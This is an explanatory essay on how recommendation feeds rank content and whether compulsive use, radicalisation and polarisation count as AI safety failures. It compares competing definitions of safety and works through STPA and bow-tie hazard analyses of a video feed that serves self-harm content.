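# What counts as a safety failure in recommendation and personalisation systems

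## How feeds choose what to show, and what engineers mean by safety

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for a particular person. They fill the main feeds of Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. They also pick the next song on a streaming service, the products on a shop's front page and the accounts a social network suggests following. Most recommender systems personalise, which means they use data about the user to choose what to show. Chatbots increasingly personalise what they say, too.

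Critics blame recommendation and personalisation systems for compulsive use, damage to mental health, radicalisation and political polarisation. Almost everyone agrees that these would be bad if the systems caused them, but people disagree about whether they are safety failures, meaning harms or hazards that somebody should have prevented by the standard of some safety framework. Some people count every harm from an AI system as a safety matter, while others count only injury to body or mind. Others say the failure lies in the goal that engineers gave the system, and still others would treat the whole subject as a matter of consumer protection, free speech or politics. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a feed works and what safety engineers meant by their terms before anyone applied them to feeds.

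### From billions of posts to one screen

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely for each user, so it chooses what to show in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academic and industry specialists, describes four. The platform removes items that break its rules, gathers candidates using a quick method, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order so that, for instance, one account does not fill the whole screen.

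X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its code. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that, in the March 2023 version, each request for a feed started from roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user followed. X (2026) published a newer version in May 2026. In that version, one component fetches recent posts from followed accounts, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts similar to those the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted words. A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, then uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. These include liking the post, replying to it, lingering over it,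 muting its author and reporting it.

The estimates are based on how similar users responded to similar posts, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Similarity comes mostly from behaviour. Two users are alike if they engaged with the same posts, and two posts are alike if the same users engaged with them. By Narayanan's arithmetic, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their behaviour on more than half a million videos. Even so, predictions about any one person are poor. On most platforms, he reports, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. He thinks the systems are powerful in the aggregate, where they are good at finding posts that will appeal to a large audience or to a small,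 receptive one.

Feeds predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. A company may care about advertising revenue, whether users come back next year, and perhaps even public life, but software can't use those aims directly to decide whether to show this video to this person now. It can use engagement, because users respond to each item, or don't, within seconds. Engineers therefore optimise engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.

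The stages are starting to merge. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance, and *UNIQUE* (2026), from Baidu, each describe a single system that both gathers and ranks candidates. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two ranking stages at the Russian streaming service Yandex Music. That model still orders songs by adding up several predictions with fixed weights.

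### One number per post

A list of fifteen probabilities does not put posts in order. For that the system needs one number per post, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the predicted probabilities of the different actions, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the points that the company gives to each action. The score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

and the highest scores go to the top of the feed. On X, muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that looks likely to annoy the user loses points.

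In an invented example, post A is a photograph of a sunset, which a certain user has a 0.20 chance of liking and a 0.02 chance of commenting on. Post B is a political provocation, which the same user has a 0.10 chance of liking and a 0.10 chance of commenting on.

| | Like worth 1, comment worth 5 | Like worth 1, comment worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 |
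| Post B | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

The provocation ranks well above the sunset when a comment is worth 5, but below it when a comment is worth 1. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both columns, and the company has changed only the comment weight. The order flips at a weight of 1.25. Li and Gao also separate the two halves of the formula. They write that estimating how a user will react is forecasting, while deciding how much each reaction is worth is a judgment the platform makes.

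Companies often revise how much weight they give each kind of engagement. In 2023, X gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In August 2026, it published new weights that cut the reply to 5. Narayanan observed in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that the company kept the weights separate from the code because engineers adjust them so frequently.

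Facebook's history suggests that a single weight in a feed's scoring formula can have large effects. In 2018 the company introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions", intended to favour posts from friends and family over those from brands and media. Documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The following year Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he adds that nobody outside the company can be sure.

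Choosing the right weights may not be enough. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking system, calibrated the simulation on posts about the 2024 American election, and tried different weights. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of posts linking to unreliable sources relative to other posts, and sometimes increased it. The gap narrowed when they changed the form of the scoring rule so that likes and reposts could lift a post only if it had enough predicted replies and quotes. A simulation is weaker evidence than a trial on X itself, but the result is a reason to examine the whole scoring rule, including the decision to add the predictions together.

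Some platforms don't use a sum of this kind. YouTube ranks videos mainly by how long it expects a person to watch. It ranked them by clicks until 2012, but changed the measure because it had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. Other systems train a neural network to produce the score directly, but as Moehring and colleagues explain, someone must first assign a value to each past like or follow. The company's judgment is then harder to find because it is in the training data.

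### The feedback loop

The app logs what the user likes, skips and pauses on in the feed, and engineers use the log to update the model. In the Yandex trial, the company updated the model every ten minutes, and the version in service had usually learned from events less than an hour old. The trial also gives a fair idea of what companies count as success. Among the users who got the new model, the number listening for at least seven minutes a day rose by 1.41% and total listening time rose by 1.62%. Lipkina and colleagues say they did not establish any long-term effects.

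Logging and retraining create a feedback loop. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes it as a chain: behaviour becomes data, data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. A 404 Media article, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, describes an ordinary case. A user sees a post from a politician she dislikes and argues with it in the replies. The system counts her reply as engagement and sends her more posts of the same kind, which give her more to argue with, even if no one at the company decided that she should be angry.

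Such loops can magnify chance differences. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead moved up the list, drew more attention and pulled further ahead. A few came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between groups that started under identical conditions. A song's quality, as judged by people who could not see the rankings, predicted its success poorly. MusicLab did not personalise its rankings, so ranking by past behaviour is enough to start a loop.

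The people who make the content also respond to the ranking. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer for Fox News who recalled that the channel deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments. The supply of posts therefore changes with the ranking, and users' tastes may change too, which researchers call preference shift. This makes it hard to divide the blame. Narayanan regards the outcome as a joint product of the algorithm and its users, and rejects both the account in which the algorithm drags people into rabbit holes and the one in which people simply go where they like. The loop can also be harmless, as when a person who lingers over gardening videos gets more of them.

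Chatbots personalise differently from feeds. Many store notes from earlier conversations, such as the user's job, worries or preferred tone, and the software adds relevant notes to the text that the model processes before it answers. Companies also collect ratings, typically a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can use them to train later versions towards answers that people rated highly. While the notes tailor replies to one user, training on ratings changes the model for everybody and uses approval as a proxy, much as a feed uses clicks.

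### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers who work on aircraft, reactors and railways have their own terms for danger, and much of the dispute over feeds is about how far those terms apply. Their field, system safety, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. On this view, inspecting a ranking model's code or data is not enough to certify it as safe, because its safety also depends on how and where people use it.

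*Harm* is damage to a person, a group or a society. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm. A level crossing whose barriers stay up as a train approaches is in a hazardous state even if no car comes. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a small chance of a nuclear meltdown can be a greater risk than frequent bruises.

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers consider a system safe when its risk is acceptable, even if it is not zero. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson (2025) writes that people want planes that very seldom crash, medicines with few deadly side effects, and social media that does not do too much damage to mental health. She does not say how much is too much, and the size of the platforms makes a threshold hard to choose.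 If a feed seriously harmed one user in 100,000, any single user might reasonably accept that risk, but on a platform with two billion users, 20,000 people would be harmed.

None of these definitions specifies which kinds of damage count. For decades, system safety engineers counted only death, injury and damage to property, and more recently they added damage to the environment. Fearnley and colleagues attribute this narrow scope partly to conditions between the 1950s and the 1980s, when the field spread through the nuclear, aviation and similar industries. Machines then mostly followed fixed rules, had few links to one another and could do little to society at large. Physical damage was also uncontroversial, which kept safety regulation out of politics, and it was comparatively easy to observe and count. Engineers considered psychology mainly as a cause of accidents. For example, a cluttered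 cockpit display worries them because an overloaded pilot reacts slowly and may crash.

These are reasons of history and convenience, and they do not show that other harms matter less. The point about counting is harder to dismiss, because an engineer who cannot estimate how likely or how severe a harm is cannot say whether the risk is acceptable. Feeds complicate this further because whether an item is harmful can depend on who sees it, as Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, points out in *Recommender systems and algorithms*. Material that promotes self-harm is more dangerous to someone who is already ill. The hazard in such cases lies in the match between item and person, which the recommender system produces.

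### Three harms that behave differently

Compulsive use, radicalisation and polarisation differ in whom they harm, how quickly, and how well anyone can measure the damage. Public debate tends to treat them as one problem, but these differences matter a good deal when estimating risk.

Compulsive use is use that a person wants to limit and repeatedly fails to limit, whether or not it amounts to a clinical addiction. Most of the harm falls on the user, for example through lost sleep, and Moehring and colleagues stress that the total amount of use can be harmful even if no single item is objectionable. One bad night has effects by the next morning, but a habit takes longer to form. Platforms log every session, but someone who happily watches for three hours may leave the same log as someone who spends those hours wishing to stop, so researchers have to ask them. Short tests can also mislead.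 Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Studies consistently find heavy use and mental illness together, but Lerman, who is highly critical of the platforms, grants that whether heavy use causes the illness is still disputed.

Radicalisation is movement towards extremist beliefs or support for political violence. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 144 articles, classes it as an effect on individuals. That suits a researcher tracking one person's views or viewing, but it leaves out the victims. A convert to an extreme cause may be content with it, and the people who suffer most may be strangers who never used the platform. Radicalisation is also hard to measure, because beliefs can drift for years while an attack takes minutes, and because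 it is rare. If a feed moved one user in 100,000 to support violence, an experiment on 50,000 people would more likely than not contain no such person. Researchers can record which videos a system recommends much more easily than how those videos affect anyone's convictions.

It is hard to name a victim of polarisation. Critics of feeds worry most about affective polarisation, which is dislike of people on the other political side rather than disagreement over policy. Pappalardo and colleagues note that the literature contains at least twelve definitions of polarisation, and they class it as a systemic harm. A systemic harm is harm to institutions, groups or society that is not simply the sum of injuries to individuals. Narayanan draws the same boundary. If social media damages the mental health of millions, he counts that as harm to individuals, however many people are affected, but he counts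 the weakening of journalism or science as harm to society. Moehring and colleagues add that systemic harms tend to arise from feedback loops and to be difficult to reverse, so a better algorithm may not undo what a worse one did.

Surveys can track how much partisans dislike each other, but it is much harder to tie a change in that dislike to a feed. A company's standard tool is the A/B test, in which a random group of users gets a changed feed and everyone else keeps the old one. The method assumes that the two groups do not affect each other, but in politics they do. Users with the old feed still talk to users with the new one, read the same newspapers and live under the same government. If the new feed increases partisan dislike across a whole country, it may rise in both groups, and the test will understate the effect or miss it. Comparing whole regions would help somewhat, but news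 and arguments also cross regional borders.

The older, physical definition of harm covers these cases only when they lead to physical injury, for instance when a radicalised person attacks someone. A wider definition could include users who cannot stop scrolling but exclude voters coming to despise one another. It could also include both, but engineers would then have to estimate risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. Which of the three harms should a safety framework cover?

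## The view that every harm from an AI system is a safety matter

On the broadest view, a safety framework should cover all three. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition sets no minimum severity and does not distinguish bodily from social harm. A feed's ranking model is an AI system, so research on how to stop a feed from depriving teenagers of sleep or setting voters against one another would qualify.

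This defines a field of research, which is not quite the same as defining when a product has failed. Someone could accept that polarisation is a proper subject for safety researchers and still doubt that any particular feed has fallen short of a standard. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field's boundary still matters because it influences which researchers read one another, whose projects get funding and which experts politicians consult.

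### What researchers profess and what they apply

Many safety researchers would probably say that they already accept the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt that they act on it, and use a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger to explain why. Haslanger distinguishes a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which determines how they sort cases. For example, a restaurant critic's manifest and operative concepts of a good restaurant differ if he claims to judge only the food but never gives high marks to a place with plastic chairs.

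The evidence for such a gap in AI safety comes mostly from how people describe the field. An influential 2016 paper that set its early technical agenda referred to reducing "unintended and harmful behavior", which would cover many harms. Wikipedia's entry also begins broadly, with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasises long-term and "long-tail" risks, meaning roughly catastrophes. The main reason given for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is that powerful misaligned AIs may be the greatest danger civilisation has faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to safety or outside it.

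These quotations show that people describe the field inconsistently, but they are weaker evidence of what researchers do. An operative concept is about practice, so a count of grants, hires or conference papers would test the claim better.

The more important part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is about which concept of safety would be best to have. They want one that explains why the recognised research projects belong together and that helps to reduce harm. They point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions hides this common cause.

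Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to judge which concept of safety reduces harm. The first funds projects and consults experts according to how much they are expected to reduce harm of any kind. The second does this only for catastrophes from future systems, a restriction that some defend. The third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third communities will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm than the one they chose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer under the broad definition by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it was expected to prevent the most harm.

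The unrestricted community does better in this comparison almost by definition, because it is defined as the one that chooses by expected harm reduction. A real funding body has to estimate that reduction, and it has no common unit for lost sleep, a terrorist attack and a rise in partisan dislike. If people judge a narrow range of harms better than a wide one, a narrower field could do more good. Still, the argument is a fair reason to ask anyone who would leave polarisation out for a better justification than that safety researchers have usually worked on something else.

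The Safety Conception also has limits. It covers research on the harm done by concentrated private power, but whether a company is entitled to decide what a nation reads is a question of legitimacy, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini say does not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. They also place justice for people whom a system has already harmed partly outside the conception. In a footnote, they add that safety research assumes that the outcome it studies is harmful and that researchers could, with enough information, measure whether it has happened. Self-injury easily meets both conditions, but polarisation may not.

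### Rights and democracy

In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a more political case for a broad definition of safety in *Science*. Their article, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", opposed a narrow technical approach. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the approach they called for instead as sociotechnical safety, which studies a system's risks together with the society around it. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes their central argument, that without checks people use advanced digital technologies to gain power and money at the expense of democracy, human rights and social justice, and that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too". By that reasoning,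 a feed with flawless software could still be unsafe, because its owner's aims are part of the danger.

Nelson told Albergotti that the broad meaning is also the older one. She said that academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always used it, and that the British government narrowed it when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. She added that the American vice president, speaking that same weekend, had included young people's mental health. Albergotti also quotes critics who think the word is being used so broadly that it means too little.

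Some researchers have since tried to work across the divide. Kirk-Giannini and a researcher from the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its concern with existential risk, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System safety engineers have reached a similarly broad view of safety by studying crashes. In older methods of analysis, engineers assume that accidents begin when a part fails, so they estimate how often each part will fail and combine the figures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built her approach around accidents that these methods miss. One example is the 1999 crash of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut off the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*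 that the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded in the air. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The software therefore registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified.

Another of their cases involves no danger to anyone. A car rental company near the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the boats triggered the device. The whole ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

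If accidents can arise from the way working parts interact, engineers have to look at more than the parts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI; AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The paper criticises developers for treating good scores on tests of bias or alignment as proof of safety, when such scores describe one component. One of its examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. The model used each patient's past costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because less was spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, it underestimated their needs without malfunctioning.

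Kroll and colleagues also count the organisation as part of the system. They cite Haugen's testimony that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls, and the report that its chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News". They draw on Raji and Dobbe (2023) for the general claim that AI safety is as much a social, organisational and economic matter as safety in older complex systems.

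Leveson's method also covers more than the traditional physical damage. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything unacceptable to the stakeholders, and their examples include lost reputation and lost customer satisfaction. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, list polarisation as a possible loss. They tried the method on a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to speed up the work, and found 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. After merging duplicates they still had 50 hazards, while Leveson and Thomas advise working with no more than about ten.

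The list from the trail chatbot included a high maintenance burden for the developers, which most people would not call a harm. In this respect the engineering approach is broader than the Safety Conception, and somebody still has to decide which losses deserve attention.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are happy for safety researchers to use such methods but deny that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. If it were, a project's method would determine whether it belonged to the field, which would lose philosophical work on whether advanced AI systems would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with Kroll and colleagues more about feeds than about AI in general. Kroll and colleagues refuse to discuss risks from hypothetical future systems, which they think distract from real ones, whereas the Safety Conception includes research on both.

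### A hazard analysis of a video feed

Leveson and Thomas's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, gives the broad view something that the Safety Conception lacks, a way to get from a harm to a standard that a product can fail to meet. It starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the design. For a video feed, an analyst might begin with two:

- L1: a user is injured or dies.
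- L2: a user's mental illness gets worse.

The analyst then names a hazard. In STPA, a hazard must lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions, and it must be something that the designers can control. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that might carry it to a town. A feed's designers cannot control whether a user is in distress, but they can control what the feed shows. The hazard is therefore:

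- H1: the feed shows one user a long, concentrated run of videos about self-harm. [L1, L2]

Next the analyst draws the system as a loop. The ranking system serves videos, receives viewing time as feedback, and uses it to update its estimate of what the user wants. An action is unsafe if it leads to the hazard in a particular context. Here, the unsafe action is serving more self-harm videos while the user is in distress. The cause is that the user watched the earlier ones for a long time and the system treated this as interest. Leveson and Thomas keep the cause out of the description of the action so that the analyst will look for other causes too.

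The same loop describes the lander, as Thomas (2024) sets it out in *STPA Introduction*.

| | Mars Polar Lander | Video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Leg sensors signal a touchdown in mid-air | A distressed user watches for a long time |
| What the software infers | The craft is on the ground | The user wants more of the same |
| Unsafe action | It cuts the engines | It serves more self-harm videos |
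| Loss | The lander crashes | The user becomes more ill or is injured |

The parallel is close, but the lander's software was wrong, whereas the ranking system's prediction that the user will keep watching may be correct. The mistake is to treat that prediction as a reason to serve the videos. A more accurate model would not fix this mistake and might prolong the run of videos.

The analyst derives a design constraint by restating the hazard as a prohibition, so the feed must not show any user a long, concentrated run of videos about self-harm. A second constraint requires the system to detect and break such a run if one begins. To prevent the unsafe action itself, the ranking system must not serve more of this material on the basis of viewing time alone. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution at this stage. The company might cap such videos, ask users what they want to see,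 or give more weight to other signals.

Someone also has to decide how long a run must be to count as "long". The handbook's aircraft examples leave similar values unspecified, such as within how many seconds of landing the brakes must act, but engineers can calculate those from the aircraft's speed and the length of the runway. They would need clinical evidence to set the length of a run in the feed.

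A feed can get into something like this state. Dazed reported a test in which researchers posed as teenagers on TikTok, watched half an hour of recommended videos and liked those about body image, mental health or eating disorders. Accounts set up to look vulnerable received 12 times as many self-harm videos as the standard teenage accounts. Because the researchers liked videos as well as watching them, the test does not show the effect of viewing time alone.

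### When the loss is "a more divided society"

STPA is less suited to losses that build up slowly, as Tran (2025) found in *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Tran interviewed 12 women at university in Hue, Vietnam, and identified three things lost through habitual use: time, the ability to concentrate, and a sense of self not fixed to an online persona. The analysis identified 17 unsafe actions, including letting users dismiss their own screen-time alarms and basing product decisions on engagement. Unlike in the lander's case, most of the features worked as the company intended, so there was little point in searching for malfunctions.

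One session on TikTok does no visible damage, and nobody can say how many would harm a user's concentration. Tran therefore stopped trying to define a hazardous level of lost concentration and instead analysed each occasion on which a user opened the app out of habit. This is a sensible way to get usable constraints, but they protect users' concentration only if the habit erodes it, and 12 interviews cannot establish that.

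Polarisation is harder still. Under STPA, "a more divided society" counts as a loss because some stakeholders find it unacceptable. But Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that engineers developed the method for technologies where people agree on what is unsafe. Nobody wants a plane to crash, but a campaign for voting rights may be justified even if it divides a country. Narrowing the loss to affective polarisation helps, though some partisans will say the other side has earned their dislike.

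The hazard has to be a state of the feed, so an analyst could write that the feed favours posts expressing contempt for the other political side, but not that society is divided. Engineers could measure and change what the feed favours. Physics explains how aircraft that fly too close together can collide, but the idea that contemptuous posts divide a country is a hypothesis about people, and STPA offers no way to test it.

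The unsafe action is harder to specify because whether an action is unsafe depends on its context. Braking an aircraft, for example, is right after landing but wrong during take-off. Placing a scornful post near the top of a feed may be wrong if the post merely insults people but right if it exposes a corrupt minister, and distinguishing these cases requires a political judgment. Any harm would also come from millions of placements together, since no single one matters much.

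Even so, the analyst can produce a constraint, for example that the feed must not rank a post higher because it expresses contempt. Engineers could check whether a feed obeys this constraint. They would find it much harder to tell whether it had made the country less divided, because A/B tests measure such effects poorly.

They would also have to decide whether the constraint's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), STPA does not focus on how likely a risk is. That matters less in aviation, where few people object to keeping aircraft apart. A rule against contempt would reduce the audience for some justified criticism, so a company or regulator would want to know how much division the rule prevented.

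The result then depends largely on who names the losses. Leveson and Thomas allow managers, governments or customers to name them. Tran assigns most of the responsibility to the Vietnamese government, whose cybersecurity law already aims to protect "social order" online. A government that regarded criticism of itself as division could use the same steps to derive a constraint requiring platforms to suppress that criticism. An analyst who followed Lazar and Nelson would list the loss of free expression alongside the loss of social peace. STPA allows stakeholders to rank the two losses but does not supply reasons for the ranking.

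## The view that only bodily and psychological harm counts

Fearnley and colleagues, ten researchers at the University of York in fields from safety engineering to law, propose that system safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm, but nothing else. Engineers would assess whether a feed makes people ill or miserable, and leave polarisation, discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms to ethics and policy. This narrower definition of harm would spare safety engineers from having to rank free expression against social peace, which is a political choice.

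Ibrahim Habli, one of the ten, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which leaves open what kinds of harm count. The York proposal specifies them by separating safe AI from ethical AI. A safe system keeps the risk of physical and psychological harm acceptably low, and an ethical system must also avoid social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms. Fearnley and colleagues call safe systems a subset of ethical ones, but their definitions imply that ethical systems are a subset of safe ones. For example, a feed that hid job advertisements from women without their knowledge might distress nobody, and so count as safe, but still be unjust.

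### Why stop at psychological harm?

The York group's first reason is practical. Fearnley and colleagues argue that the usual methods of risk assessment don't work for systemic harms because such harms are indirect, develop over long periods and depend on politics, culture and the economy. A tester can see that a chatbot's answer encourages self-harm, but can't tell from any single answer or recommendation that a country will become more divided. They think psychological harm is easier to assess because researchers have spent two decades collecting mental health data and improving the questionnaires that measure distress.

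Their other reason is that a concept covering every value is no longer useful. They cite the philosopher John Tasioulas, who commented on the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023). He said the summit's declaration stretched "safety" from catastrophes and threats to life and limb to human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and colleagues take this as a warning about overloading the term. But Tasioulas also hoped the broader usage was an admission that the earlier focus on existential risk had been too restrictive, so his comment is weak support for a narrow definition.

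Albergotti, whom they also cite, is a better one. He compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No agency or profession could do all of that, he argues, and mixing the tasks would expose the less political ones to political fights. But his comparison covers only physical harm, so taken strictly it would exclude the psychological harms that the York group wants to add.

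Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, later traced how the word's meaning had widened, using the psychologist Nick Haslam's theory of concept creep. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. It now also covers single or unintended acts (vertical creep) and the behaviour of adults at work (horizontal creep). Fearnley and Habli class addictive feeds as vertical creep, because "harm to health" now includes reduced wellbeing as well as serious injury, and damage to democracy as horizontal creep. The York proposal covers milder harms to health (vertical creep) but excludes new kinds of harm (horizontal creep). The later paper no longer includes a judgement on whether the widening is an improvement.

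### The precedent of social media

Fearnley and colleagues chose psychological harm partly because it is easier to measure. They also argue that legislators faced a similar problem with social media, where older rules for static websites did not suit platforms full of users' posts, and that new laws tied online safety to psychological risk. Their main example is the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*. Section 234 defines harm as "physical or psychological harm" for all of the Act except its part on communications offences.

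The same section includes cumulative harm, which can arise when a person repeatedly encounters a kind of content, including "as a result of algorithms". The definition therefore covers a teenager made ill by seeing two hundred videos about dieting in a week, even if a single video would not have harmed her.

The York group also cites Australia's 2024 law barring children under 16 from social media, and at least 50 bills that American states had enacted to protect children online. Fearnley and colleagues extend the argument to chatbots by analogy, saying that chatbots resemble social media in their global reach and their reliance on large amounts of data. The argument applies directly to feeds, because feeds are what worried the legislators.

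However, a statute is limited evidence of what safety means. It records what a parliament could agree to regulate, and a parliament may leave out political harms to protect free speech, even if it considers them dangerous. Fearnley and colleagues also write that there is ample evidence that platforms can induce symptoms of depression and addiction, although researchers still dispute how much of the link is causal.

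### Why an upsetting product can still be safe

The York group defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This threshold is low, so passing frustration, sadness, anger and alienation count as well as mental illness. Fearnley and colleagues considered requiring something more serious, such as a diagnosis, but thought the definition would then no longer reflect what users experience.

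Recommending a sad film does not in itself make a streaming service unsafe, because the risk of harm must also be unacceptable, and that depends on severity as well as likelihood. Suppose the film makes nine viewers in ten cry, and a run of dieting videos causes one viewer in 10,000 to relapse into an eating disorder. The film harms far more people by the York definition, but they recover within the hour and probably wanted to cry. An assessor could reasonably find the risk from the dieting videos unacceptable, even though a relapse is rare.

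Whoever decides what is acceptable therefore largely determines what counts as a safety failure. Fearnley and Habli write that no universal standard exists and that such decisions involve value judgments. These judgments are harder for distress than for physical injury, because distress is sometimes the right response. Accurate reporting of a massacre upsets people, and a platform could reduce their distress by hiding the reports. An assessor who counted that as making the platform safer would be making the kind of political choice that the narrower definition was meant to avoid.

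### A bow tie for a feed

To show that engineers could assess psychological harm with tools they already have, Fearnley and colleagues use bow-tie analysis, named after the shape of its diagram. They draw on a review by Koessler and Schuett (2023), *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, which sets out the steps:

1. Write the event to prevent in the centre, at the knot of the tie.
2. List its possible causes on the left.
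3. Between the causes and the knot, add preventive controls, which are measures to stop the event.
4. List its possible consequences on the right.
5. Between the knot and the consequences, add reactive controls, which limit the damage once the event has happened.
6. In fuller versions, note the escalation factors that could weaken each control, and add measures against them.
7. List the routine work, such as audits and training, that keeps the controls effective.

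In the York example, a chatbot's toxic output is at the knot of the bow-tie diagram. One cause is poor monitoring by developers, and one preventive control is more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. The consequences are minor and major psychological harms, and one reactive control is a limit on how much someone can use the chatbot.

The same steps work for a feed that serves self-harm material. The event at the knot is the hazard from the earlier analysis, a long, concentrated run of self-harm videos shown to one user. A simple version might look like this:

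| Side of the knot | Cause or consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Filters miss self-harm videos | Staff review videos that are spreading quickly |
| Left | The ranking system treats long viewing as interest | The system ignores viewing time for this subject |
| Right | The user becomes distressed | The app breaks off the run and offers a helpline |
| Right | The user's illness gets worse | The app keeps the subject out of the feed for some months |

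Uploaders who invent code words for self-harm are an escalation factor, because they make the filters less effective. The company could have specialists update the list of terms every week. Another escalation factor is a product manager who switches off the viewing-time rule because they need more watch time. The company could allow only the safety team to change that rule. Fearnley and colleagues suggest a more general preventive control, which is to have algorithms prioritise measures of psychological safety over engagement.

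The diagram is quick to draw and exposes gaps. For example, it can show that a company has good filters but nothing on the right-hand side, and so is relying on the filters never to fail. Koessler and Schuett explain that the method's weakness is that it assumes a straight line from cause to consequence and ignores interactions. In a feed, distress can lead to longer viewing and so to more of the same videos. The consequence on the right then becomes a cause on the left, which the bow tie cannot show. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to begin with a bow tie and to use STPA, which models feedback, for more complicated problems. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, is more critical and lists the bow tie among tools whose assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

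### Where the three harms fall

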